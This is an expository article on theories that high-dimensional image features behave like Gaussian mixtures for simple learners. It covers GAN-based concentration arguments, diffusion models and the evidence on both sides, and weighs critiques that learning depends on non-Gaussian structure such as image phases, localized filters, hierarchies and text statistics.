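Image generators turn Gaussian noise into pictures that look like photographs. Mohamed El Amine Seddik, Cosme Louart, Mohamed Tamaazousti and Romain Couillet built a theory of real data on this fact. Their argument requires images to be smooth functions of Gaussian noise, but not Gaussian themselves. For a family of simple algorithms, such images behave like a Gaussian mixture in high dimension.

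### From noise to concentrated vectors

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a vector $z$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, the generator produces a new image from each new draw of $z$.

The generator applies its layers one after another, so an image has the form

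$$x=F_N(\cdots F_2(F_1(z))\cdots).$$

If layer $F_i$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_i$, the whole generator stretches them by a factor of at most $L_1L_2\cdots L_N$. Lipschitz maps preserve concentration, and the noise $z$ is concentrated, so the images are concentrated too. Researchers often pass images through a second network and work with its features instead of the pixels. That network has the same kinds of layers, so the features are also a Lipschitz function of $z$.

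Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data...*, call a random vector $x$ concentrated if every 1-Lipschitz function $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|>t\big)\ \le\ C\,e^{-(t/\sigma)^q},$$

where $C$ and $\sigma$ do not grow with the dimension. Lipschitz images of Gaussian noise have $q=2$. The class is much larger than the Gaussian family. If we rescale a Gaussian vector along its principal directions so that its coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, they also become independent. The coordinates of a concentrated vector can still depend on one another after this step, as one would expect for photographs.

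A conditional GAN also receives a class label, so it amounts to a separate generator for each class, and no single smooth map has to produce all the classes. Each class has its own concentrated distribution, and the dataset is a mixture of these distributions.

### The Lipschitz constant of a generator

Seddik and colleagues go through the common layer types and show that each is Lipschitz.

| Layer | What it does | Lipschitz constant |
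|---|---|---|
| Fully connected or convolutional | Computes $Wx+b$ | Largest singular value of $W$ |
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with zero | 1 |
| Max pooling | Keeps the largest value in each patch | 1 if the patches do not overlap |
| Residual | Computes $x+F(x)$ | At most 1 plus the constant of $F$ |
| Batch normalization, after training | Shifts and rescales each coordinate | Largest rescaling factor |

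The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector.

Any network made of these layers is Lipschitz, but its constant $L$ can be very large. Fifty layers that each double distances could stretch them by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and the concentration inequality would then give no information. The argument works only if $L$ stays bounded as the images and networks grow.

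Spectral normalization, a technique for stabilizing GAN training, can keep $L$ under control. The standard version divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value at every training step, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, a large conditional GAN, and tried a gentler version that only lowers the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ to a ceiling $\sigma_*$:

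$$W\ \leftarrow\ W-\max(0,\sigma_1-\sigma_*)\,u_1v_1^\top ,$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the corresponding singular vectors.

Seddik and colleagues prove that this rule controls $L$ in a simplified model of training, in which every step adds Gaussian random numbers to the weights. If the step size is $\eta$ and a layer has $d_{i-1}$ inputs and $d_i$ outputs, its Lipschitz constant ends up at no more than about

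$$\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\eta^2d_id_{i-1}}$$

with high probability. The bound doesn't depend on the width if $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to one over the width. With $\sigma_*=2$ and $\eta^2d_id_{i-1}=1$, it is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ per layer. Ten such layers could still stretch distances by a factor of $5^5=3{,}125$, so the guarantee is independent of width but weakens exponentially with depth.

Real training follows gradients instead of random steps. Brock and colleagues found that the largest singular values of some layers in BigGAN's generator grew throughout training and exploded when training collapsed. Limiting these values stopped the growth but did not prevent the collapse, so they had to end training early. A single trained generator also cannot show that $L$ stays bounded, because that claim concerns a sequence of growing generators. Seddik and colleagues in effect assume boundedness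 and use the random-walk result as support.

### A theorem about inner products

Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are $n$ feature vectors with $p$ entries each. The Gram matrix

$$G=\frac1p\,X^\top X$$

contains the inner product of every pair of samples, divided by $p$. Many algorithms use the data only through this matrix. For example, spectral clustering finds groups by looking at its leading eigenvectors.

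The theorem concerns the matrix $R(s)=(G+sI)^{-1}$ for $s>0$. It has the same eigenvectors as $G$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $G$ becomes $1/(\lambda+s)$, so knowing $R(s)$ for every $s$ is equivalent to knowing $G$. Suppose $n$ and $p$ grow at a fixed ratio, the number of classes stays bounded, and the class means have length at most of order $\sqrt p$. Seddik and colleagues prove that

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}R(s)-\tilde R(s)\big\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{p}}\right),$$

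where $\tilde R(s)$ is an explicit matrix that depends on the data distribution only through the mean and covariance of each class. A Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances has the same $\tilde R(s)$. The eigenvalues of its Gram matrix therefore have the same limiting distribution, and the leading eigenvectors contain the same amount of information about the classes.

The case of one class with mean zero and covariance $C$ shows why. A standard identity gives the diagonal entries of $R(s)$:

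$$R_{ii}(s)=\frac{1}{s\,\big(1+\tfrac1p\,x_i^\top Q_{-i}\,x_i\big)},\qquad Q_{-i}=\Big(\frac1p\sum_{j\ne i}x_jx_j^\top+sI\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $Q_{-i}$ leaves out sample $i$, so it is independent of $x_i$. For fixed $Q_{-i}$, the average of $x_i^\top Q_{-i}x_i/p$ is $\mathrm{tr}(CQ_{-i})/p$, which involves the distribution of $x_i$ only through its covariance. Because $x_i$ is concentrated, the quantity typically differs from its average by only about $1/\sqrt p$. We can therefore replace it with a single number $\delta$ for all the samples. Leaving out one sample barely changes the matrix, which leads to a closed equation:

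$$\delta=\frac1p\,\mathrm{tr}\left[C\left(\frac np\,\frac{C}{1+\delta}+sI\right)^{-1}\right].$$

The equation depends only on the covariance, the ratio $n/p$ and $s$. For example, with $C=I$, $n=p$ and $s=1$, it becomes $\delta^2+\delta=1$, so $\delta\approx0.618$. The average of $1/(\lambda+1)$ over the eigenvalues of $G$ is then $1/(1+\delta)$, which is also about 0.618, whatever the shape of the concentrated distribution.

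The error contains a logarithm because the bound must hold for all $n$ samples at once, and the largest of $n$ fluctuations of size $1/\sqrt p$ is of order $\sqrt{\log n/p}$. For the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, $\sqrt{\log p/p}$ is about 0.06. Concentration also ensures that $R(s)$ for a single dataset is close to its average, since $R(s)$ is a Lipschitz function of $X$ with constant $2/(s^{3/2}\sqrt p)$.

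With several classes, the class means add a few eigenvalues to $G$ that stand out from the rest, but only if the means are far enough apart. Below that threshold, the leading eigenvectors contain no information about the classes. The threshold is the same as for the matching Gaussian mixture.

The theorem covers algorithms that rely on simple functions of $G$, such as spectral clustering, principal component analysis and the least-squares support vector machine, a classifier closely related to ridge regression. It does not cover the lasso. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) points out that two datasets can have the same inner products and still give different lasso results. For example, applying the same rotation to every sample leaves $G$ unchanged, but the lasso fit changes because the lasso penalizes each coordinate's weight separately. Logistic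 regression depends on $G$ in a more complicated way than ridge regression does and needs a separate proof.

### Pizzas, mushrooms and hamburgers

To test the theorem, Seddik and colleagues used BigGAN to generate 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers. They passed the images through ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-201, three networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks produce between 1,920 and 4,096 features per image. For each network, they compared the Gram matrix of the features with that of samples from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. The histograms of eigenvalues matched, and so did the arrangement of the classes along the two leading eigenvectors.

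They then repeated the comparison with real ImageNet photographs of the same three foods. The theorem does not guarantee a match for real images, but the real features also agreed with their Gaussian mixture. The eigenvalues matched again for 600 images in six classes and six more networks.

Seddik and colleagues also measured classification accuracy on 6,000 generated and 6,000 real images in six classes. They computed features with nine networks and trained a linear support vector machine on the leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, using two thirds of the images for training. As they varied the number of eigenvectors, the training and test accuracies for both kinds of image followed those for Gaussian data with the same means and covariances.

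These results are stronger evidence about trained features than about photographs. All the networks had learned to classify ImageNet, so they had probably placed the classes far apart. When class means are well separated, most models with the right means and covariances predict high accuracy, regardless of the distribution's finer shape. The eigenvalue comparison is less open to this objection because it also involves variation within classes.

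### How a rich distribution can look like a plain mixture

A linear classifier for three classes computes three scores and picks the class with the largest. If the central limit theorem makes the scores nearly Gaussian within each class, the classifier's accuracy depends only on their means, variances and correlations, which follow from the mean and covariance of each class. Two features may be related in a way that no Gaussian could reproduce, but this affects accuracy only if it changes one of the three scores.

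The matching mixture also retains a lot of information. With 2,048 features, each class covariance has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A trained network also turns complicated visual patterns into simple statistics. If one of its features responds to pizza crust, that feature's average will be higher for pizzas than for mushrooms. The Gaussian mixture can reproduce that difference, even though a Gaussian model of the pixels would never generate a crust.

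The matching mixture needs only a fixed number of Gaussians, typically one per class. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) stress in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* that this makes the result informative, since mixtures of enough Gaussians can approximate almost any distribution.

### From inner products to generalized linear models

Work after 2020 extended the argument to classifiers that the Gram-matrix theorem does not cover. In *The Unexpected Deterministic and Universal Behavior of Large Softmax Classifiers*, Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2021) concluded that the softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, performs as it would on a Gaussian mixture, even though it solves a nonlinear problem. They supported this with experiments on features of GAN images.

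Earlier theorems required the label to depend on a weighted sum of the features or latent variables. For generalized linear models, Dandi and colleagues also allow the label to be the class itself, as is usual with a conditional generator. Their main assumption is that a central limit theorem holds within each class, which is Montanari and Saeed's condition applied to one class at a time.

Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, the training error converges to its value on the Gaussian mixture, even for non-convex losses. Under further conditions, the test error and other functions of the trained weights also converge to their values on the mixture. The theorem also applies to several models trained on the same data, such as an ensemble that averages its members' predictions.

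The remaining task is to show that the central limit theorem holds for the data in question. Dandi and colleagues prove it for random features of a Gaussian mixture, with a smooth nonlinearity and no large individual weights. For a trained generator, they report an experiment instead of a proof, using a conditional GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST. They passed the generated images through 1,176 random features, estimated the class means and covariances from a million samples, and trained classifiers to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. The training and test errors closely followed those for the ten-component Gaussian mixture, for both ridge and logistic regression. Because random features mix all the pixels, they make a Gaussian score more likely, so this test is easier to pass than one on raw pixels.

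Dandi and colleagues also give a heuristic reason to expect the central limit theorem to hold for concentrated vectors. If a random vector's norm hardly varies, Sergey Bobkov's version of the projection theorem implies that most of its projections are nearly Gaussian. For a concentrated vector with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, variation in the norm contributes an error of order $\sqrt{\log p/p}$. But the proof does not identify the exceptional directions, and training may well lead to them. Dandi and colleagues describe finding these directions as an open problem.

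Concentration alone does not guarantee the central limit theorem that Dandi and colleagues need. For example, take 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers and replace the first, $z_1$, with $\tanh(3z_1)$. This map has Lipschitz constant 3, so the resulting vector is concentrated, but its first coordinate has two sharp peaks, near $-1$ and $+1$. That coordinate has almost no effect on the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, because it is only one of 3,072 terms in every inner product. If the label is the sign of $z_1$, however, a good classifier will put most of its weight on that coordinate, and its scores will also have two peaks. The Gram-matrix theorem applies to this distribution, but the central limit theorem does not hold along the direction the classifier relies on.

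### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are structured differently from GANs. They start from an array of pure noise the size of the image and remove it in many small steps, each using a trained network called a denoiser. Ghane and colleagues ask whether the images these models generate also behave like a Gaussian mixture.

The number of steps makes it harder to bound the Lipschitz constant. If each of 256 steps stretched distances by only 5%, together they could stretch them by a factor of about 270,000. Ghane and colleagues therefore assume that each step is a contraction, meaning that it never increases distances, except on inputs whose probability is exponentially small in the dimension $d$. For an $M$-Lipschitz function $f$ of the final image and $N$ steps, they obtain

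$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|>t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2M^2}\Big)+2Nc_1e^{-c_2d},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The last term accounts for the exceptional inputs.

The evidence for the contraction assumption is indirect. Ghane and colleagues followed 10,240 images through the sampling process and found that the norm decreased at every step. But a map can shrink every norm and still stretch distances. For example, a function that is zero up to $x=1$ and then rises with slope 3 to reach 1.5 at $x=1.5$ never increases $|x|$, yet it triples distances between points in the rising part. The denoiser also contains self-attention layers, which are not Lipschitz over their whole domain. Ghane and colleagues expect these layers to be well behaved on typical inputs but could not verify this.

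The bound above also assumes starting noise of variance 1, but the sampler in Ghane and colleagues' experiments starts from noise with a standard deviation of 80, which replaces $M$ with $80M$. An image with 12,288 values between $-1$ and 1 has a norm of at most 111, so the larger bound is of little use unless the steps shrink distances by a large factor overall. Ghane and colleagues do report that images from two independent starting points end up much closer together than the starting points, but this doesn't rule out stretching between neighbouring points.

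Their tests support the conclusion better than the theorem does. They used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels to generate 10,240 images in each of 20 classes, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the raw pixels. They then trained linear classifiers on generated images and on samples from the mixture, with between 128 and 4,096 training images per class. Over about 1,200 training runs for each kind of data, the classifiers' accuracy on the two kinds matched at every training size, whether they were separating many classes or only two. These classifiers minimized squared error on the class probabilities. Accuracy also matched in a less thorough trial with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The Gram matrices of the two kinds of data had closely matching eigenvalues, apart from a small discrepancy among the smallest ones.

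No existing universality theorem accounts for this match, as Ghane and colleagues acknowledge. They state one for least-squares classifiers, but the standard way to satisfy its conditions requires variances of similar size in all directions. In the generated images, the leading variances within a class fall as a power of their rank, with an exponent between about 1 and 1.4. If that power law held across all 12,288 directions, the effective dimension would be only about 7 to 60. The norm of such data varies noticeably from image to image, so we can no longer safely replace $x_i^\top Q_{-i}x_i/p$ with a constant, as the Gram-matrix proof does. Either the theorems can be extended to power-law covariances, or linear classifiers are insensitive to this variation for some other reason.

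### From generated images to real ones

All these theorems concern the output of a function applied to Gaussian noise. Real photographs come from cameras, so the argument applies to them only insofar as they resemble generated images. Seddik, Tamaazousti and Couillet (2019), in *Pourquoi les matrices aléatoires expliquent l'apprentissage ?*, a French precursor of the BigGAN paper, state that their conclusion applies to real data if one equates real images with images that a GAN could generate. Couillet and Liao (2022) use the same reasoning in *Universality and Real Data*, a chapter of their textbook, to explain why random matrix theory predicts results on real datasets so well.

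The resemblance between generated and real images is weak evidence that real images are concentrated too. People judge generated images one at a time, but concentration is a property of the whole distribution. If a generator produced only typical photographs, every sample would look convincing. Its output could be concentrated even if rare, extreme photographs kept the real distribution from being concentrated.

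The measured agreement is better evidence, and several experiments include real images. Besides the ImageNet results, the 2019 paper compared real MNIST test digits with a Gaussian mixture and found the same behaviour as for digits from a GAN. Ghane and colleagues generated high-resolution images of four classes, including churches and French horns, computed ResNet features, and trained logistic regression on the leading eigenvectors. The first three or four eigenvectors were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on real photographs. However, accuracy that high makes it hard to distinguish one model of the data from another. All of these experiments also used features from networks trained to classify images.

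The evidence from less processed images is less favourable. Ghane and colleagues recount that Loureiro and colleagues' Gaussian predictions for logistic regression matched the results on GAN images but failed on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Both the images and the labels differed between these tests, so either could explain the failure. A neural network had labelled the GAN images, while the CIFAR-10 labels were the real categories. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) also used a convolutional GAN to generate data, and took their labels from a small network applied to the noise vector. Artificial labels of this kind may be easier for a Gaussian model than the difference between an animal and a truck.

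Agreement between real data and a Gaussian mixture doesn't establish that the data are Lipschitz images of Gaussian noise. Random matrix theory gives the same eigenvalue distribution for many data distributions that are not concentrated in this sense, including some with heavier tails. The experiments therefore support using Gaussian mixtures for these features and algorithms more directly than they support the proposed explanation. Ghane and colleagues' experiment on raw pixels comes closest to separating the usefulness of the mixture from the explanation, since it used real categories and no feature network. However, it compared the mixture only with generated images, not with ImageNet photographs of the same 20 classes.

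## The case that learning depends on structure a Gaussian lacks

A small artificial dataset shows how a Gaussian mixture can miss a task completely. Each input is a list of $d$ independent coin flips, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the first three:

$$y=x_1x_2x_3.$$

When the label is $+1$, the first three bits are $(+,+,+)$, $(+,-,-)$, $(-,+,-)$ or $(-,-,+)$, each with probability 1/4. Each bit is positive in half of these patterns, and any two bits agree in half of them. The class therefore has mean zero and identity covariance, and so does the class with label $-1$. The matching Gaussian mixture consists of two identical Gaussians, so no classifier can beat 50% accuracy on it. On the original data, the product of the first three bits always equals the label. The classes first differ in a third-order statistic, the average of $x_1x_2x_3$, which is $+1$ in one class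 and $-1$ in the other.

The Gaussian prediction is still correct for some learners. With unlimited data, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero here, because no single bit is correlated with the label. The opposite of the majority vote among the three bits is a linear rule that is right 75% of the time, but minimizing the logistic loss does not lead to it. A learner that can multiply coordinates does better, but a kernel that treats all triples of bits alike needs on the order of 4.8 billion samples, which is roughly the number of triples among 3,072 bits. A brute-force search over the triples needs only about 50 samples, since a wrong triple matches 50 labels with probability $2^{-50}$.

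The example is a problem for models that describe each class by its mean and covariance. If we instead keep the labelling rule and replace only the inputs with Gaussian $z$, the label becomes the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$, which a learner can still compute exactly.

Sebastian Goldt helped develop the theory of Gaussian equivalence but has become one of the main critics of relying on it, including in a 2023 talk titled *The Gaussian world is not enough*. Goldt's group studies the non-Gaussian structure of images, while Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and others model images and text as hierarchies of parts.

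### Edges and phases

The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) combine the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, and vice versa. Each result looks like a noisy version of the photograph that supplied the phases.

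Phases matter so much because an edge is a sudden change in brightness, which requires many waves to rise together at the same place. Shifting each wave by a random amount makes the edge disappear. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that images rebuilt from their phases alone closely resemble the output of standard edge detectors.

Suppose the data are translation-invariant, meaning that shifting every image leaves the distribution unchanged. The eigenvalues of the covariance are then the average squared amplitudes of the sine waves that make up the images, and the covariance contains no information about their phases. In a translation-invariant Gaussian, the phases are independent and uniformly random. Its samples have the right mix of coarse and fine detail, but edges and objects appear only by chance.

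Phase matters little for some images. *Modelling local phase of images and textures with applications in phase denoising* (2018) describes natural textures that are approximately Gaussian and change little when their phases are distorted, while the same distortion severely changes images with objects. Translation invariance is also only approximate in real datasets. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds correlations between different waves in CelebA portraits and ImageNet patches. Random phase shifts would destroy these correlations, so the covariance of a set of portraits contains some information about phases, presumably because faces tend to be in the same place.

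To test whether classifiers use phases, Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. Swapping the phases between the two classes made the network's predictions worse by the end of training, though not at first. In another experiment, they gave both classes the same amplitudes, so only the phases differed. A Gaussian mixture fitted to these patches would have two nearly identical components, as in the three-bit example, yet the network learned to tell the classes apart.

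Ricci and colleagues also explain in theory why this should be hard. They construct two classes of $N$-dimensional inputs that have the same mean and covariance and differ only in how the phase of one wave is distributed. The difference first appears in fourth-order cumulants. A neuron with random initial weights has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt N$ with the relevant wave, and the useful signal in the loss is the fourth power of that, or $1/N^2$. If all waves have equal variance, they prove that a neuron trained on a fresh sample at each step learns nothing from far fewer than $N^3$ samples and succeeds with somewhat more. For $N=3{,}072$, $N^3$ is 29 billion.

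Networks learn from photographs much sooner than that, apparently because of the covariance. If the relevant wave has a variance of about $\sqrt N$ instead of 1, the signal grows by a factor of $N$. Ricci and colleagues conjecture from a partial derivation that the number of samples needed then grows only slightly faster than $N$. In their experiments, networks, including a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, learned from phases much faster with natural amplitudes than with equal ones. The covariance can therefore affect how quickly a network learns a task even when it is identical in both classes.

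### Filters that form only on non-Gaussian inputs

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether non-Gaussian structure changes what a network learns. They generated 28 by 28 images by drawing correlated Gaussian pixels $z_i$ and computing

$$x_i=\frac{\mathrm{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)},$$

where erf is an S-shaped function and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When $g$ is small, the images are nearly Gaussian. When it is large, most pixels are close to one of two values, with sharp edges between light and dark regions. The task was to distinguish images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from images with a correlation length of 5.6.

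Ingrosso and Goldt trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, which reached over 98% accuracy. About half the neurons developed localized filters, with large weights in one small region of the image and almost none elsewhere. When they trained the same network on Gaussian images whose covariance in each class matched that of the original images, no localized filters formed, and the weights became wave patterns that covered the whole image.

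They also compared the measured test error with the error predicted by Gaussian equivalence in a smaller network with 400 inputs. The two agreed early in training but diverged when the filters became localized. A localized filter adds up only a few neighbouring pixels, so the central limit theorem no longer makes its output Gaussian. For a fixed gain and correlation length, these images are Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise and therefore concentrate, so this is another case where concentration does not guarantee that Gaussian predictions hold.

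Ingrosso and Goldt used a simplified model with one neuron to trace localization to the fourth-order cumulant. They split the equation for the weights into a part that depends on the covariance and a part that depends on this cumulant. Without the cumulant part, the weights did not localize at any value of $g$.

Non-Gaussian inputs do not always produce localized filters, however. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) analyze one neuron and find that filters localize if the pixels have sufficiently negative excess kurtosis and fail to localize if it is sufficiently positive. Excess kurtosis compares the fourth moment with that of a Gaussian. It is negative when values bunch near two extremes and positive when the tails are heavy. For distributions whose density is constant on ellipsoids, the weights become sine waves even when the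 kurtosis is infinite.

Training on real photographs also produces localized filters, perhaps through a different mechanism. The first layer of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet contains Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) shows that independent component analysis (ICA) finds similar filters in ImageNet patches. ICA first rescales the data to identity covariance and then finds the least Gaussian projections, so its filters cannot come from the covariance. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance, finds waves that extend across the whole patch.

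In three convolutional networks, the outputs of the first-layer filters became sharply less Gaussian between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, just as the Gabor filters formed. The excess kurtosis of these outputs rose, whereas in Ingrosso and Goldt's network it fell. So although the synthetic images show that higher-order statistics can shape a network's filters, they are probably not a good model of how this happens on photographs.

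Finding non-Gaussian directions can take a lot of data. In a model with one such direction among $d$, about $d$ samples contain enough information to detect it, but efficient algorithms need about $d^2$. Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA, the most popular version of ICA, needs about $d^4$. On ImageNet patches, it succeeded with about $d^2$ samples. They attribute this to photographs being strongly non-Gaussian.

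### Labels built from nested rules

Cagnetta, Wyart and their co-workers start from a different property of images and text, which is that their parts are made of smaller parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into the random hierarchy model. To generate an input, the model replaces a class label with $s$ high-level features, as one might describe a picture by its face, body and background. It then replaces each feature with $s$ lower-level ones, and so on for $L$ levels, which produces a string of $d=s^L$ symbols.

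At each step there are $m$ equally good replacements, called synonyms. The rules are random but fixed, and no group of symbols can stand for two different features, so the string always determines the label. With 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, $s=2$, $m=8$ and $L=3$, for example, the inputs are all $8^8\approx16.8$ million strings of eight symbols. They don't lie on a low-dimensional surface, and a learner can't rely on smoothness either, because changing one symbol can change the label.

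With $n_c$ classes, a convolutional network deeper than the hierarchy learns the task from about

$$P^*=n_c\,m^L$$

examples, or 4,096 in this case. For fixed $m$ and $s$, this number grows as a power of the input length $d$. Two-layer networks, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on two-level hierarchies, needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with $d$. Deep networks also failed in this way when the training set-up kept their features almost unchanged.

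A counting argument gives the formula for $P^*$. Because the rules are random, a group of $s$ neighbouring symbols occurs somewhat more often in some classes than in others, and its synonyms have the same class frequencies. With $v$ symbols per level and $P$ training examples, the relative size of these differences and of the sampling noise are about

$$\text{signal}\approx\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}},\qquad \text{noise}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_c\,mv}{P}}.$$

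They are equal at $P=n_cm^L$. With more data, a network can recognize synonyms by their shared correlation with the label and represent them the same way. This shortens the string by a factor of $s$, and the next layer can do the same with the features one level up.

Cagnetta and colleagues checked the explanation by choosing rules that make every group equally common in every class. Deep networks then stayed close to random guessing even when they trained on over 90% of all inputs. Learning the product of all $d$ bits is a special case of this task. A hierarchy is therefore learnable in practice only if it produces fairly simple correlations with the label. A Gaussian mixture may retain some of these correlations, but it has no synonyms for a deep network to discover.

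Showing that real data have this structure is harder. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, should require between 1,000 and 30,000 images if it has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. Modern networks need a comparable number. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and a range this wide could easily include the right number by chance.

Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) offer more direct evidence in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*. They add noise to an image or a text, remove it with a diffusion model, and see what has changed. If the data is hierarchical, the changes should come in correlated chunks that become very large at a critical noise level. They found this pattern in both images and text. Changes in Gaussian data would also be correlated, but the size of the chunks should vary smoothly with the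 noise, without a critical level.

Fractals are another hierarchical model of images. Repeatedly applying a few shrinking maps produces a figure whose parts resemble the whole, as in many natural shapes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) lists several projects that use such figures to pretrain image models.

### Text

Text is further from Gaussian than images are. The simplest representation of a token is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's coordinate and a 0 in the coordinate of every other vocabulary entry. A linear model's score on this vector is a single weight rather than a sum of many terms, so the central limit theorem does not apply. A sample from the Gaussian surrogate has nonzero values in every coordinate and does not correspond to any token.

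Token frequencies are also very uneven. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes the law as holding approximately in almost all languages. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) measured exponents of 0.935 on WikiText-2 and 0.944 on OpenWebText, close to the exponent of 1 in Zipf's law. With an exponent of exactly 1 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the 100 most common tokens make up about 45% of the text, while the token at rank 25,000 appears once in about 285,000 tokens. The excess kurtosis of that token's coordinate is also about 285,000, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

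This imbalance affects training. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it. If token frequencies fall as a power of rank with an exponent of 1 or less, gradient descent performs worse as the vocabulary grows, and Zipf's law is the worst case.

Text also has long-range dependence. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict how fast a language model improves with more data. The prediction starts from two measured power laws. The correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, falls towards its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$.

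With $P$ training tokens, the sampling noise in a correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$. Correlations are therefore detectable up to a distance $n^*$ at which $(n^*)^{-\beta}\approx P^{-1/2}$, so $n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the tokens within that distance, its remaining excess loss is the uncertainty at $n^*$:

$$\text{excess loss}\ \propto\ (n^*)^{-\gamma}\ \propto\ P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

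TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, has $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, which gives an exponent of 0.185. The exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Both exponents agree with the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

The correlations that determine $\beta$ involve only pairs of tokens, so a Gaussian could reproduce them. The other exponent, $\gamma$, depends on the joint distribution of whole passages. Cagnetta and colleagues could not measure $\gamma$ by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of trained networks. The theory therefore predicts the effect of more data partly from the observed effect of more context. They expect kernels and shallow networks to improve more slowly, because these models cannot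 learn quickly within the available context. The experiments covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of commercial models.

A power law in the loss is not by itself evidence for this mechanism. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, observe scaling laws even for data without power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. The agreement on the exponent's value is more convincing than the power law.

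In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchy on text more directly by training tree-shaped models that combine neighbouring tokens two at a time. On TinyStories, these models predicted the next token about as well as the best available estimates for contexts of up to about 8 tokens. With longer contexts they fell behind deep transformers, possibly because the training method was not yet good enough. These results support a tree as a description of short phrases, but not yet of whole paragraphs.

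### The reply from the Gaussian side

These results show what a Gaussian cannot represent, but not how much of a particular learner's error depends on it, so one can accept them and still use Gaussian models. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, the filters learned on Gaussian images looked completely different, yet accuracy was only slightly lower. The classes in that task differed in their covariance, which favours Gaussian models, but the experiment still shows that a network's features can change a lot with little change in its error.

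The random hierarchy model is also consistent with the accurate predictions Karkada and colleagues made for kernels, because kernels cannot exploit a hierarchy efficiently. If photographs are hierarchical, that would help explain why deep networks outperform kernels, and the predictions for kernels would remain as accurate as before.

Even on text, second-order statistics can be enough for a simple learner. Enoch and Dohmatob give each token a random vector of $N$ numbers and train a linear model to predict the next token with squared loss. The increase in loss from a small $N$ depends on a threshold given by the same equation as in unpenalized kernel regression, with token frequencies in place of eigenvalues and $N$ in place of the number of samples. The theory's predictions closely match measurements on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, although one-hot tokens are extremely non-Gaussian. Das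 and colleagues themselves use a Gaussian surrogate of hierarchical features to study how the best learning rate changes with the complexity of the text, though they do not present it as a causal explanation.

The reply is weakest for the cotton and lace patches with equal amplitudes, where a Gaussian mixture would predict near-chance accuracy but a trained network does better. But Ricci and colleagues created that case by removing the difference in amplitudes. In unaltered images, classes usually also differ in their means and covariances, and a classifier may get most of its accuracy from those differences.

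## Whether the labels depend on non-Gaussian directions

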